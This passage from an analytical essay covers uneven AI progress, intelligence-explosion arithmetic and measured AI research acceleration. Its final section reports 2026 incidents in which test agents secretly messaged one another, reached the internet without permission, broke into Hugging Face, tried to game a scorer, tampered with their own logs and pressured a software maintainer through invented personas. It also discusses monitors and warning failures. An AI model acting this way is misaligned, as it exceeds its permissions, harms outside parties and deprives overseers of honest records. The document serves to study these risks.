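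Newer scores are easy to misread. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 72.6 percent for the company's latest model. Steel's *OSWorld 2*, a page that tracks results, lists this as a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so the figure to compare it with is 54.8 percent, not 20.6 percent. Steel also lists Claude Fable 5.1 with 41.7 percent of tasks fully completed, but Anthropic reported that result itself after changing some of the tasks and the grading. Progress has clearly been fast since June, though no two of these scores come from the same test under the same conditions.

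The contrast with mathematics also needs care, because the tests differ in age. Developers have little use for a test that models already pass, so a new test is usually hard for the AI of its time. FrontierMath came out well before OSWorld 2.0, so researchers had longer to work on it. A high score on the older test and a low score on the newer one would be likely even if AI were equally good at maths and computer use. The comparisons with humans on clocks and on the original OSWorld are therefore better evidence of unevenness than the gap between 20.6 percent and a nearly perfect score.

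### Why some abilities lag behind

Epoch AI describes two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. There may be one underlying ability, so that improving it makes a model better at everything. Or there may be many unrelated abilities, which developers improve separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. Under the first explanation, weak abilities should mostly catch up by themselves, while under the second, someone has to fund each improvement.

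The differences between Claude and other models are modest evidence for the second explanation. Anthropic concentrated on programming and long computer tasks, but this didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced maths. Both explanations are probably partly right, since early language models beat specialised programs at many tasks that nobody had trained them for.

If developers do have to work on abilities separately, some will be much harder to improve than others. Toner suggests four reasons.

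The most important reason AI progresses unevenly is that some work is easier to check than other work. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and a computer can check a maths answer or run a program millions of times. It can't quickly check a business strategy, which may take years to succeed or fail. Toner's example is arranging a summer of camps for two or three children, which isn't intellectually difficult but is hard to score because it depends on dates, reviews and which friends are going.

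Epoch AI's study of acceleration supports this explanation. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in maths and programming, and reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast on them as other models did. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers haven't trained models to work within its limits of five code submissions and no outside tools. But WeirdML also involves programming that a computer can check, and Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison, so the WeirdML result doesn't show how much ease of checking alone matters.

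AI also does better when people can give it all the relevant information as text. A programmer, for example, can paste in an entire codebase. By contrast, one of Toner's colleagues at Georgetown University manages grants through several awkward websites with partly outdated instructions, and has to know whom to call when something doesn't work. Even if someone built an AI system that could do this job, Toner doubts it would be much use at another university.

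Her third reason is that in some settings people try to make the AI fail. A scientist can use AI to analyse data without worrying about this. But a company that lets an AI agent read messages from the public has to watch for hidden instructions in them, and an army has to expect a determined enemy. AI may get better at resisting such attacks, but the attackers may improve too, so this gap is less likely to close with time alone.

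Finally, AI's physical abilities lag behind its mental ones, and Toner argues that the boundary between physical and mental work is blurred. Robots can already do some materials research by mixing powders and measuring the result, but her husband, a chemist, builds his own equipment by trial and error. Advice from a senior colleague over a video call might sound like purely mental work, but it relies on decades of laboratory experience.

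By these standards, an AI system should learn to hack long before it learns to stay free for months after an escape, because staying free would involve an active opponent, scattered information and very slow feedback. That supports the weak-link argument, at least until developers find a good way to train AI systems for long, open-ended tasks.

### Are the gaps closing?

The answer depends on whether one compares levels, growth rates or the time between abilities. The two measures of levels disagree: the spread of Hendrycks and colleagues' scores grew between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while Morris and colleagues' index of unevenness fell between two generations of Gemini. Neither result deserves much weight, because the measures cover different abilities and both have ceilings. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has units of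 equal size. Ten points in vision may be a larger or smaller gain than ten points in maths, so it isn't clear what it would mean for the levels to get closer by a given amount.

Epoch AI's indexes for separate fields can't settle this either, because Epoch rescales each of them to match its general index. A model that scores 160 in maths and 155 overall is better at maths than other models with the same overall score, but it may still be further ahead of people at programming than at maths.

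Growth rates are easier to compare, and they don't show abilities converging in general. METR found that AI was improving at computer use about as fast as at software tasks, but much more slowly at driving. Since then, reasoning models have sped up progress in maths and programming, where AI was already strong. If progress in other abilities didn't speed up as much, the gaps widened.

Lags are measured in calendar time, so they avoid the problem of units. OSWorld 2.0 allows a very rough update for computer use. If METR's formula applies with its usual β of 0.6, a model that completes 20.6 percent of tasks that typically take 1.6 hours has a horizon of about 20 minutes. METR's figures imply a computer-use horizon of about two minutes in March 2025, so the horizon doubled a little over three times in 15 months, or about once every four and a half months. The software horizon was about 100 minutes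 in March 2025, and at four months per doubling it would have passed 20 minutes around mid-2024. On this estimate, computer use was still about two years behind software in June 2026, even though AI had overtaken people on the original OSWorld test.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, because the two tests contain different tasks and OSWorld 2.0 counts a task as a failure if the model misses a single requirement. But it shows how a weakness can disappear from a particular test even though the ability hasn't caught up with others. AI got much better at using computers, but also at everything computer use was being compared with.

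A smaller gap between a model's strongest and weakest abilities wouldn't necessarily be good news. Morris and colleagues suggest that improvement in the weakest abilities may be a sign that a model is becoming able to carry out complex plans. They recommend tracking both the strongest and the weakest abilities.

Researchers currently know much more about AI's strongest abilities than about its weakest. METR notes that most benchmarks cover things AI is fairly good at, partly because tasks that are cheap to run and score are also easy to train on. It had only one or two tests of abilities with very short time horizons, so it couldn't say whether such abilities usually catch up or stagnate. The date when AI can do all of AI research will probably depend on the last few skills it lacks, which are the ones with the least data.

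## Can automated AI research turn gradual progress into a sudden takeoff?

AI research requires many skills, such as writing code, choosing experiments and judging results. If AI systems become good at most of them early, they could work on whatever AI still does badly, and abilities that seemed years away might arrive within months. A dangerous system's weaknesses would then protect people only briefly. But if AI can't do research alone until it has nearly every other ability, few weaknesses will remain by then.

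When AI speeds up AI research, it creates a research feedback loop, which becomes an intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating without more human effort. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, many years of progress at the current rate take months, but that people disagree considerably about what to conclude from measurements of AI's research ability.

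### A loop on fixed hardware

Suppose AI does all the research and has a fixed number of chips. It can still improve by making its software more efficient, so that the same chips do more work. Let A be the efficiency of the software and R the total research effort that has gone into it, with both starting at 1. If every doubling of R produces r doublings of A, then

A = R^r.

The time between doublings follows in four steps:

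1. To double A, the total effort R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. So each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research happens twice as fast.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is 1.2, the factor is 0.89 and progress speeds up. If r is 0.8, the factor is 1.19 and progress slows down, even though the AI researchers keep multiplying. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

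| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten, about a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 148 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 8 days | 20 months |

An r slightly above 1 speeds up progress far too slowly for an overnight takeoff. At an r of 1.2, the first three doublings take about 16 months instead of 18, a difference that would be hard to notice.

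The speed at the start matters as much as r. Suppose handing research to AI immediately makes it ten times as fast, because a company can run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. The first doubling takes about 18 days. At r = 1.2, all ten doublings take less than four months. Even at r = 0.8, where each doubling takes longer than the last, they take about 15 months, still four times as fast as the old rate. A research feedback loop can therefore compress years of progress into much less time without being an intelligence explosion.

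A takeoff could therefore be continuous relative to research effort, as Google DeepMind's safety plan assumes, and still look sudden to everyone outside the company. If the developer released nothing during those four months, its next model would be nearly five years ahead of the old trend. The developer's staff could have tested every version in between, but only if they stopped to do so.

### Why growth to infinity is difficult

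Davidson's 2023 forecast used a more elaborate version of this loop. He combined spending, better chips and better software into a single measure of effective computing power, then estimated how much AI would need to do a fifth of human work and how much it would need to do all of it. In his model, the remaining progress sped up as AI automated more research, which helped shorten the takeoff to about three years. He guessed roughly at many of the inputs because AI was doing very little AI research at the time.

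Later models often start with an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is larger when each new idea is harder to find than the last. If the researchers are AI systems on a fixed number of chips, L grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

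dA/dt = k × A^(1 + λ − β).

Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β. In the basic model, λ is 1 and β is 1/r, so the condition is again that r exceeds 1. When the condition holds, the equation has a *singularity*, a date at which A becomes infinite. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes six months, that date is 55 months after the start. People who use these models generally expect something to stop the growth before then.

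*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that a singularity is harder to reach than this equation suggests. One reason is that the singularity depends on the equation's exact form. If growth instead follows dA/dt = A × log(A), A grows faster than any exponential but does not become infinite at any finite date.

The more important reason is that improvements don't take effect immediately. Someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can contribute to research on the next one. The paper calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time*. If it never falls below some minimum above zero, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Progress then can't reach a singularity, however much better each generation is than the last.

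The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 where the generation time does shrink fast enough. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years and then run twice as fast themselves, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds four years. The total stays finite only if the generations shorten quickly enough. If the second generation took half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, the total time would have no upper limit, and there would be no singularity.

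The basic model gives much slower growth if improvements help only when a new AI model is ready, which here happens every three months. With r still at 1.2 and the same initial rate of research, software efficiency grows about 6,000-fold in 54 months. If every improvement helped immediately, it would grow almost 30-billion-fold in that time, because the singularity would be only a month away. Even with the delay, progress is far ahead of the old trend of doubling every six months, which would have given about 500-fold growth.

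*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that developers are very unlikely to be able to reduce the generation time to almost nothing. Improving the software that surrounds a model can take seconds, but developing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of the process and would probably run out of improvements without progress in the slow ones. The paper suggests that progress might accelerate as AI shortens the loop, then continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

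Automated research could still be dangerous even if it only made everything happen ten times as fast, because people would face a decade of progress every year. According to the paper, measurements probably can't settle in advance whether an explosion will happen. A measured r above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but r might fall later, and a small error near the threshold could reverse the prediction. The paper suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence.

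Even an explosion in efficiency might leave some of AI's weaknesses in place. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that performance might plateau on tasks where a computer can't check the answers, even with unlimited computing power. To get past that plateau, AI researchers would have to invent a better training method, not just make the existing one more efficient.

### Thorstad's objections

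The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the whole idea. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up an entire process, and that chips, energy and money are limited. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources that go into it. For example, the ratings of chess programs rose in a roughly straight line for decades while hardware improved exponentially. He thinks that predictions of such extraordinary growth need correspondingly strong evidence, and that Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers haven't provided it.

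The basic model already has ideas becoming harder to find at every value of r in the table, and progress still accelerates when r is above 1. Computer chips are a good example. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that keeping the number of transistors on a chip growing at its usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Over that period, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, which implies an r of around 5. This didn't lead to an explosion because better chips didn't do the research themselves.

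The same study implies an r well below 1 for the economy as a whole, so Thorstad's objection could still be correct for AI. Finding out would require a good estimate of r for AI software. That estimate is difficult to get because developers have hired more people and bought more chips at the same time, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

The chess argument depends on the choice of scale, since a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same point about AI progress generally. Ratings alone are therefore not enough to establish either Thorstad's claim that intelligence grows slowly or his opponents' claim that it grows exponentially.

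Thorstad's point about limited resources is certainly right in the long run, but a limit that stops growth only after a thousandfold improvement does little to protect people from the effects of that improvement. His case is most convincing against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. It gives much less reason to doubt that AI could make research several times faster for a year or two, which may be enough to cause the problems people fear from a sudden takeoff.

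### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's remaining objection, about slow steps, has some simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose AI can't speed up a share u of the work and makes the rest s times as fast. If the tasks happen one after another, the overall speed-up is

1 / (u + (1 − u)/s).

If half the work can't go any faster, the total speed-up stays below two however good AI becomes at the other half:

| Share of the work AI can't speed up | The rest is 2 times as fast | The rest is 10 times as fast | The rest is 100 times as fast |
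|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.98 |
| 10 percent | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 1 percent | 1.98 | 9.2 | 50 |

People usually cite bottlenecks as a reason to expect slow change, and the top row supports this. But the last column shows how a jump could happen. If AI does the tasks it can automate 100 times as fast as people, cutting the share it can't automate from 50 percent to 10 percent makes research between four and five times as fast. Cutting that share to 1 percent makes research more than five times as fast again. Bottlenecks can therefore keep research from speeding up much for years, then let it speed up sharply when AI learns the last few skills.

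The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but they usually don't. When coding becomes quick, they can try ideas right away instead of first spending a week on planning to avoid wasted work. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) tried to allow for this using Anthropic's figure that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

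Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend about half their time coding. In a standard economic model in which code and other work can partly replace each other, an eightfold increase in code makes a researcher √8, or 2.83, times as productive. The result hardly changes if the two are somewhat easier or harder to substitute. If code and other work were useful only in a fixed proportion, researchers could use at most twice as much code, even after moving all their coding time to the other work. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that the proportion isn't fixed.

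This depends on the new code being worth writing. AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. In an earlier METR experiment, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase is about 4.4-fold rather than eightfold, and Kwa's formula gives 2.1. Researchers may also be writing a lot of code they barely need because writing it now takes so little effort. Someone who believes in strict bottlenecks could take the eightfold increase as evidence that much of the code is useless.

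Kwa thinks 2.5 is a reasonable central estimate, though others at METR disagree. His best reply to the objection that AI writes wordier code is that code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, and then to 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and newer models aren't much wordier, so something other than wordiness must explain most of the rise.

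Making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up AI progress by a factor of less than 2.5, because experiments also need chips. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that if people become s times as fast and computing power stays the same, progress becomes about s^0.55 times as fast. With Kwa's figure of 2.83 for s, progress would be 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would require people to be 3.5 times as fast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was as useful as a fourfold speedup of its staff in everything they do, including meetings and thinking.

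Limited chips also make an explosion harder to start. In the basic model, doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the speed of research. With Greenblatt's exponent, doubling the number multiplies the speed by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. At r = 1.2, that factor is 1.22, so progress that would accelerate in the basic model slows down instead. Progress accelerates only if r is above about 1.8.

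More efficient software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would undo some of this. If a company can train the same model with half as much computing power, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that size. Greater efficiency helps less when researchers need to test an idea on the largest model they can build. How often they need to do this may decide whether the loop is strong enough, and the companies know much more about how often that is than anyone else.

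### What Anthropic and METR measured

Anthropic's public estimates of how much AI speeds up its work rose during 2026. In April, it described the effect as well short of a sustained doubling. In August, it said the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5.

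METR (2026) had already criticised the reasoning behind one of these assessments in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that a survey of staff provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it by itself. The table of bottlenecks illustrates this possibility, since research can go five times as fast while people still do a tenth of the work.

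Anthropic then gave METR much more access. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

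The published estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on the index have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got only 1.4. The gap might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or that the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

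Outsiders couldn't easily have found this acceleration, because it depends partly on models that Anthropic hadn't released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

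The company could also be progressing faster for reasons unrelated to automated research. METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain and thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI had attributed an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, which people could have invented without help from AI. According to Infobae, METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

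If progress doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast. So METR's finding is compatible with Anthropic's claim that AI hadn't yet doubled the pace of its research. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

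The staff's own estimates were much higher. In informal Slack polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Self-reports like these can be wrong. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. People may also count tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median person reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

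The figure of 12 could be accurate for the tasks people had in mind and still be consistent with METR's estimate. By the formula for bottlenecks, research would go twice as fast overall if AI made 55 percent of it 12 times as fast and didn't help with the rest.

The biggest problem with METR's assessment is that other people can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would hurt Anthropic commercially and help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was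 hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

McCandlish's concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but removing material for that reason leaves the public unable to judge the parts of the report that matter most for takeoff. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of them.

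METR's result is good evidence that the research feedback loop has started, but much weaker evidence that it will lead to an explosion. A company's rate of progress could double and then stay at that level. Most of the acceleration still came from AI assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. To show that the loop could sustain itself, researchers would need to see progress continue to accelerate without a matching increase in staff or chips.

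### The revised forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts twice in less than a year. At the end of December 2025, it moved them later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034 and fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo said progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario.

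After METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. The group distinguishes between a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research but may be worse than people at other work, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar jobs. Thezvi reports that the group's forecasters now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent.

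These forecasts put the arrival of an automated AI researcher in 2027 and give about even odds that AI will surpass the top experts at all office work by the end of that year. Together, they imply that the remaining weaknesses in AI's uneven capabilities would disappear within months. The group thinks automated researchers still mainly lack "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas, and expects the other capabilities to follow once AI has it.

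METR's report was the largest reason for the change. Lifland calculated that if METR is right about the acceleration and AI's share of it, AI is speeding up research five months earlier than it did in the *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like the one that occurred only about a 4 percent chance, and a surprise that large is a good reason to revise a forecast. But METR's report also influenced many of the other people who moved their dates forward in November, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

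Some people who follow the evidence closely changed their minds less. Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project may now be overreacting, partly because it should have moved its dates months earlier. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly.

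In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that the forecasters are relying on the wrong evidence, because benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can score, while real research is messy. He used data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and found that the tasks it could handle were much shorter than the forecasts implied. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

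Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, so he hasn't shown that METR is wrong about Anthropic. They could both be right, because METR's estimate is explicitly about well-specified tasks. In that case, AI is improving at an accelerating rate where it was already strong and more slowly at the open-ended work that research also requires, so the gap between its strongest and weakest abilities would be growing, at least for now. The AI Futures Project's forecast requires that gap to start shrinking within about a year, with automated researchers finding ways to train the abilities that people have found hardest to train.

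## Would there be warning in time? The incidents of 2026

If automated research could remove AI's remaining weaknesses within a year or two, a lot depends on whether people would see the danger coming and act on it. Gradualists hope they would. When each AI system is only slightly more capable than the last, the first ones that try to get around their operators should be bad at it. People would catch them, work out what had gone wrong and fix it before anyone built something stronger. Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on this kind of trial and error.

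A warning is useful only if four things happen in turn: someone notices the failure, they understand what it means, the news reaches people who can stop the work, and their fix holds for the next system as well as this one. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole sequence works only about 41 percent of the time.

Small steps can also make danger harder to see. Each new model differs little from one that caused no disaster, so building it looks reasonable, and every uneventful release makes worried people look more alarmist. But if each of 30 new versions has a 2 percent chance of causing an irreversible failure, the chance that at least one does is about 45 percent.

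Soares's main worry is that lessons from a weak system may not apply to a strong one. A restriction may have held only because the systems people tried it on couldn't get around it. And when abilities are uneven, a system may do badly on most tests while already being excellent at something dangerous that nobody tested.

### Ten weeks of signs at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each *agent*, a copy of a model working on its own, had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About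 700 of them later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research concluded that the agents mainly wanted to cheat on the test. Many agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use didn't allow a break-in. The agents soon worked out how to produce the proof without doing the task, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they got it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how this scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

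OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198.

The explanation took weeks to emerge. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to the test. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The fuller account of the scorer came out on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

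The signs had begun much earlier. This table combines OpenAI's timeline with details from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | Nothing yet |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | One team saw messages and forbidden internet access in late May |
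| 26 June | Gained administrator access to a shared store of software | Staff received an alert on 27 June and let the tests continue |
| 4 July | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | Opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board | Didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, began stopping the tests, and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

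OpenAI's alert came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began and three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the break-in. By then, 68 days had passed since the first message.

At least one team had noticed the behaviour in May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage didn't know how significant it was. They treated the outage as a security fault, so they closed one route and rebuilt the store. The agents had a new message board the day the rebuild finished, because the repair hadn't changed their tendency to look for such routes.

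OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI ran them on many of its training runs but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be generous, since OpenAI had been improving its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight.

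Investigators also depend on reliable records, and some agents tried to tamper with theirs. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent succeeded in altering parts of it. The alterations the investigators found were small, and the agents seem to have wanted to fool the scorer rather than people. But the investigators couldn't rule out having missed more skilful alterations, which would be harder to find.

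Their inquiry had other limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. They couldn't question the main model involved. OpenAI set the dates they covered, and the agreed scope left out the two questions that matter most for predicting the next incident: how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

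### A similar incident in British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a problem of its own a week after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

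That means Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one in five of its 43 runs, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are rough, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it.

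To measure what the models could do, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents hadn't escaped from anything. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules, though agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had started on 25 July.

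AISI's experience shows how small improvements can mislead. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and AISI's agents began misbehaving four days later. AISI could have postponed its tests in that time, though not redesigned them. OpenAI's public warning hadn't yet changed what AISI was doing, even though AISI's job is to look for this kind of danger.

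The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May, two months before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) reports that at the end of July Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* puts Anthropic's total at four incidents by September, all during tests mistakenly connected to the internet.

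The newspaper also cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, which counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the month to 7 August, up from an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Part of that rise may be due to people paying closer attention after July, so it is weak evidence that the models were getting worse.

### Expert hackers with obvious weaknesses

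The incidents fit the argument about uneven growth quite well. The agents were excellent at hacking. At Hugging Face they found and combined flaws that nobody had known about, without human direction. But they were far from superintelligent. They misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist, and sometimes blocked one another's work. AISI's agent set off the alarm itself by using an anonymity network.

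The agents also got around AI's weakness at long-term memory. OpenAI found that the unauthorised messages often began as notes an agent had left to help itself remember something. Other agents found the notes and realised they could use the same place to talk. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

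This complicates the worry that tests might miss a single strong ability. OpenAI knew that its models were good at hacking and was testing them for that reason. It didn't anticipate what hundreds of them could do together, and testing one agent at a time would have missed that, however carefully OpenAI scored the results.

Still, the agents lacked some of the abilities they needed to escape correction. They depended on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and OpenAI was able to stop the tests once it knew what was happening. If loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct a system, OpenAI hadn't lost control of its agents.

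The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "loss of control" more broadly. He told a conference in November that people were already seeing "significant loss of control events", and pointed out that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that standard Russell has a good case, because OpenAI couldn't reliably constrain agents whose activities it didn't know about. The narrower definition is more useful for judging warnings, since a warning is something people can still act on.

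### Ability and aims

An AI system may cross a line because it doesn't understand where the line is, or it may understand perfectly well and cross it anyway. Only the first is a lack of ability, like weak long-term memory. Abilities usually improve, which is a reason to expect fewer violations of the first kind, but this reasoning doesn't apply to violations the system understands.

Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part. Some refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and left. A different agent hesitated to harm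 real systems but went ahead when a fellow agent told it to.

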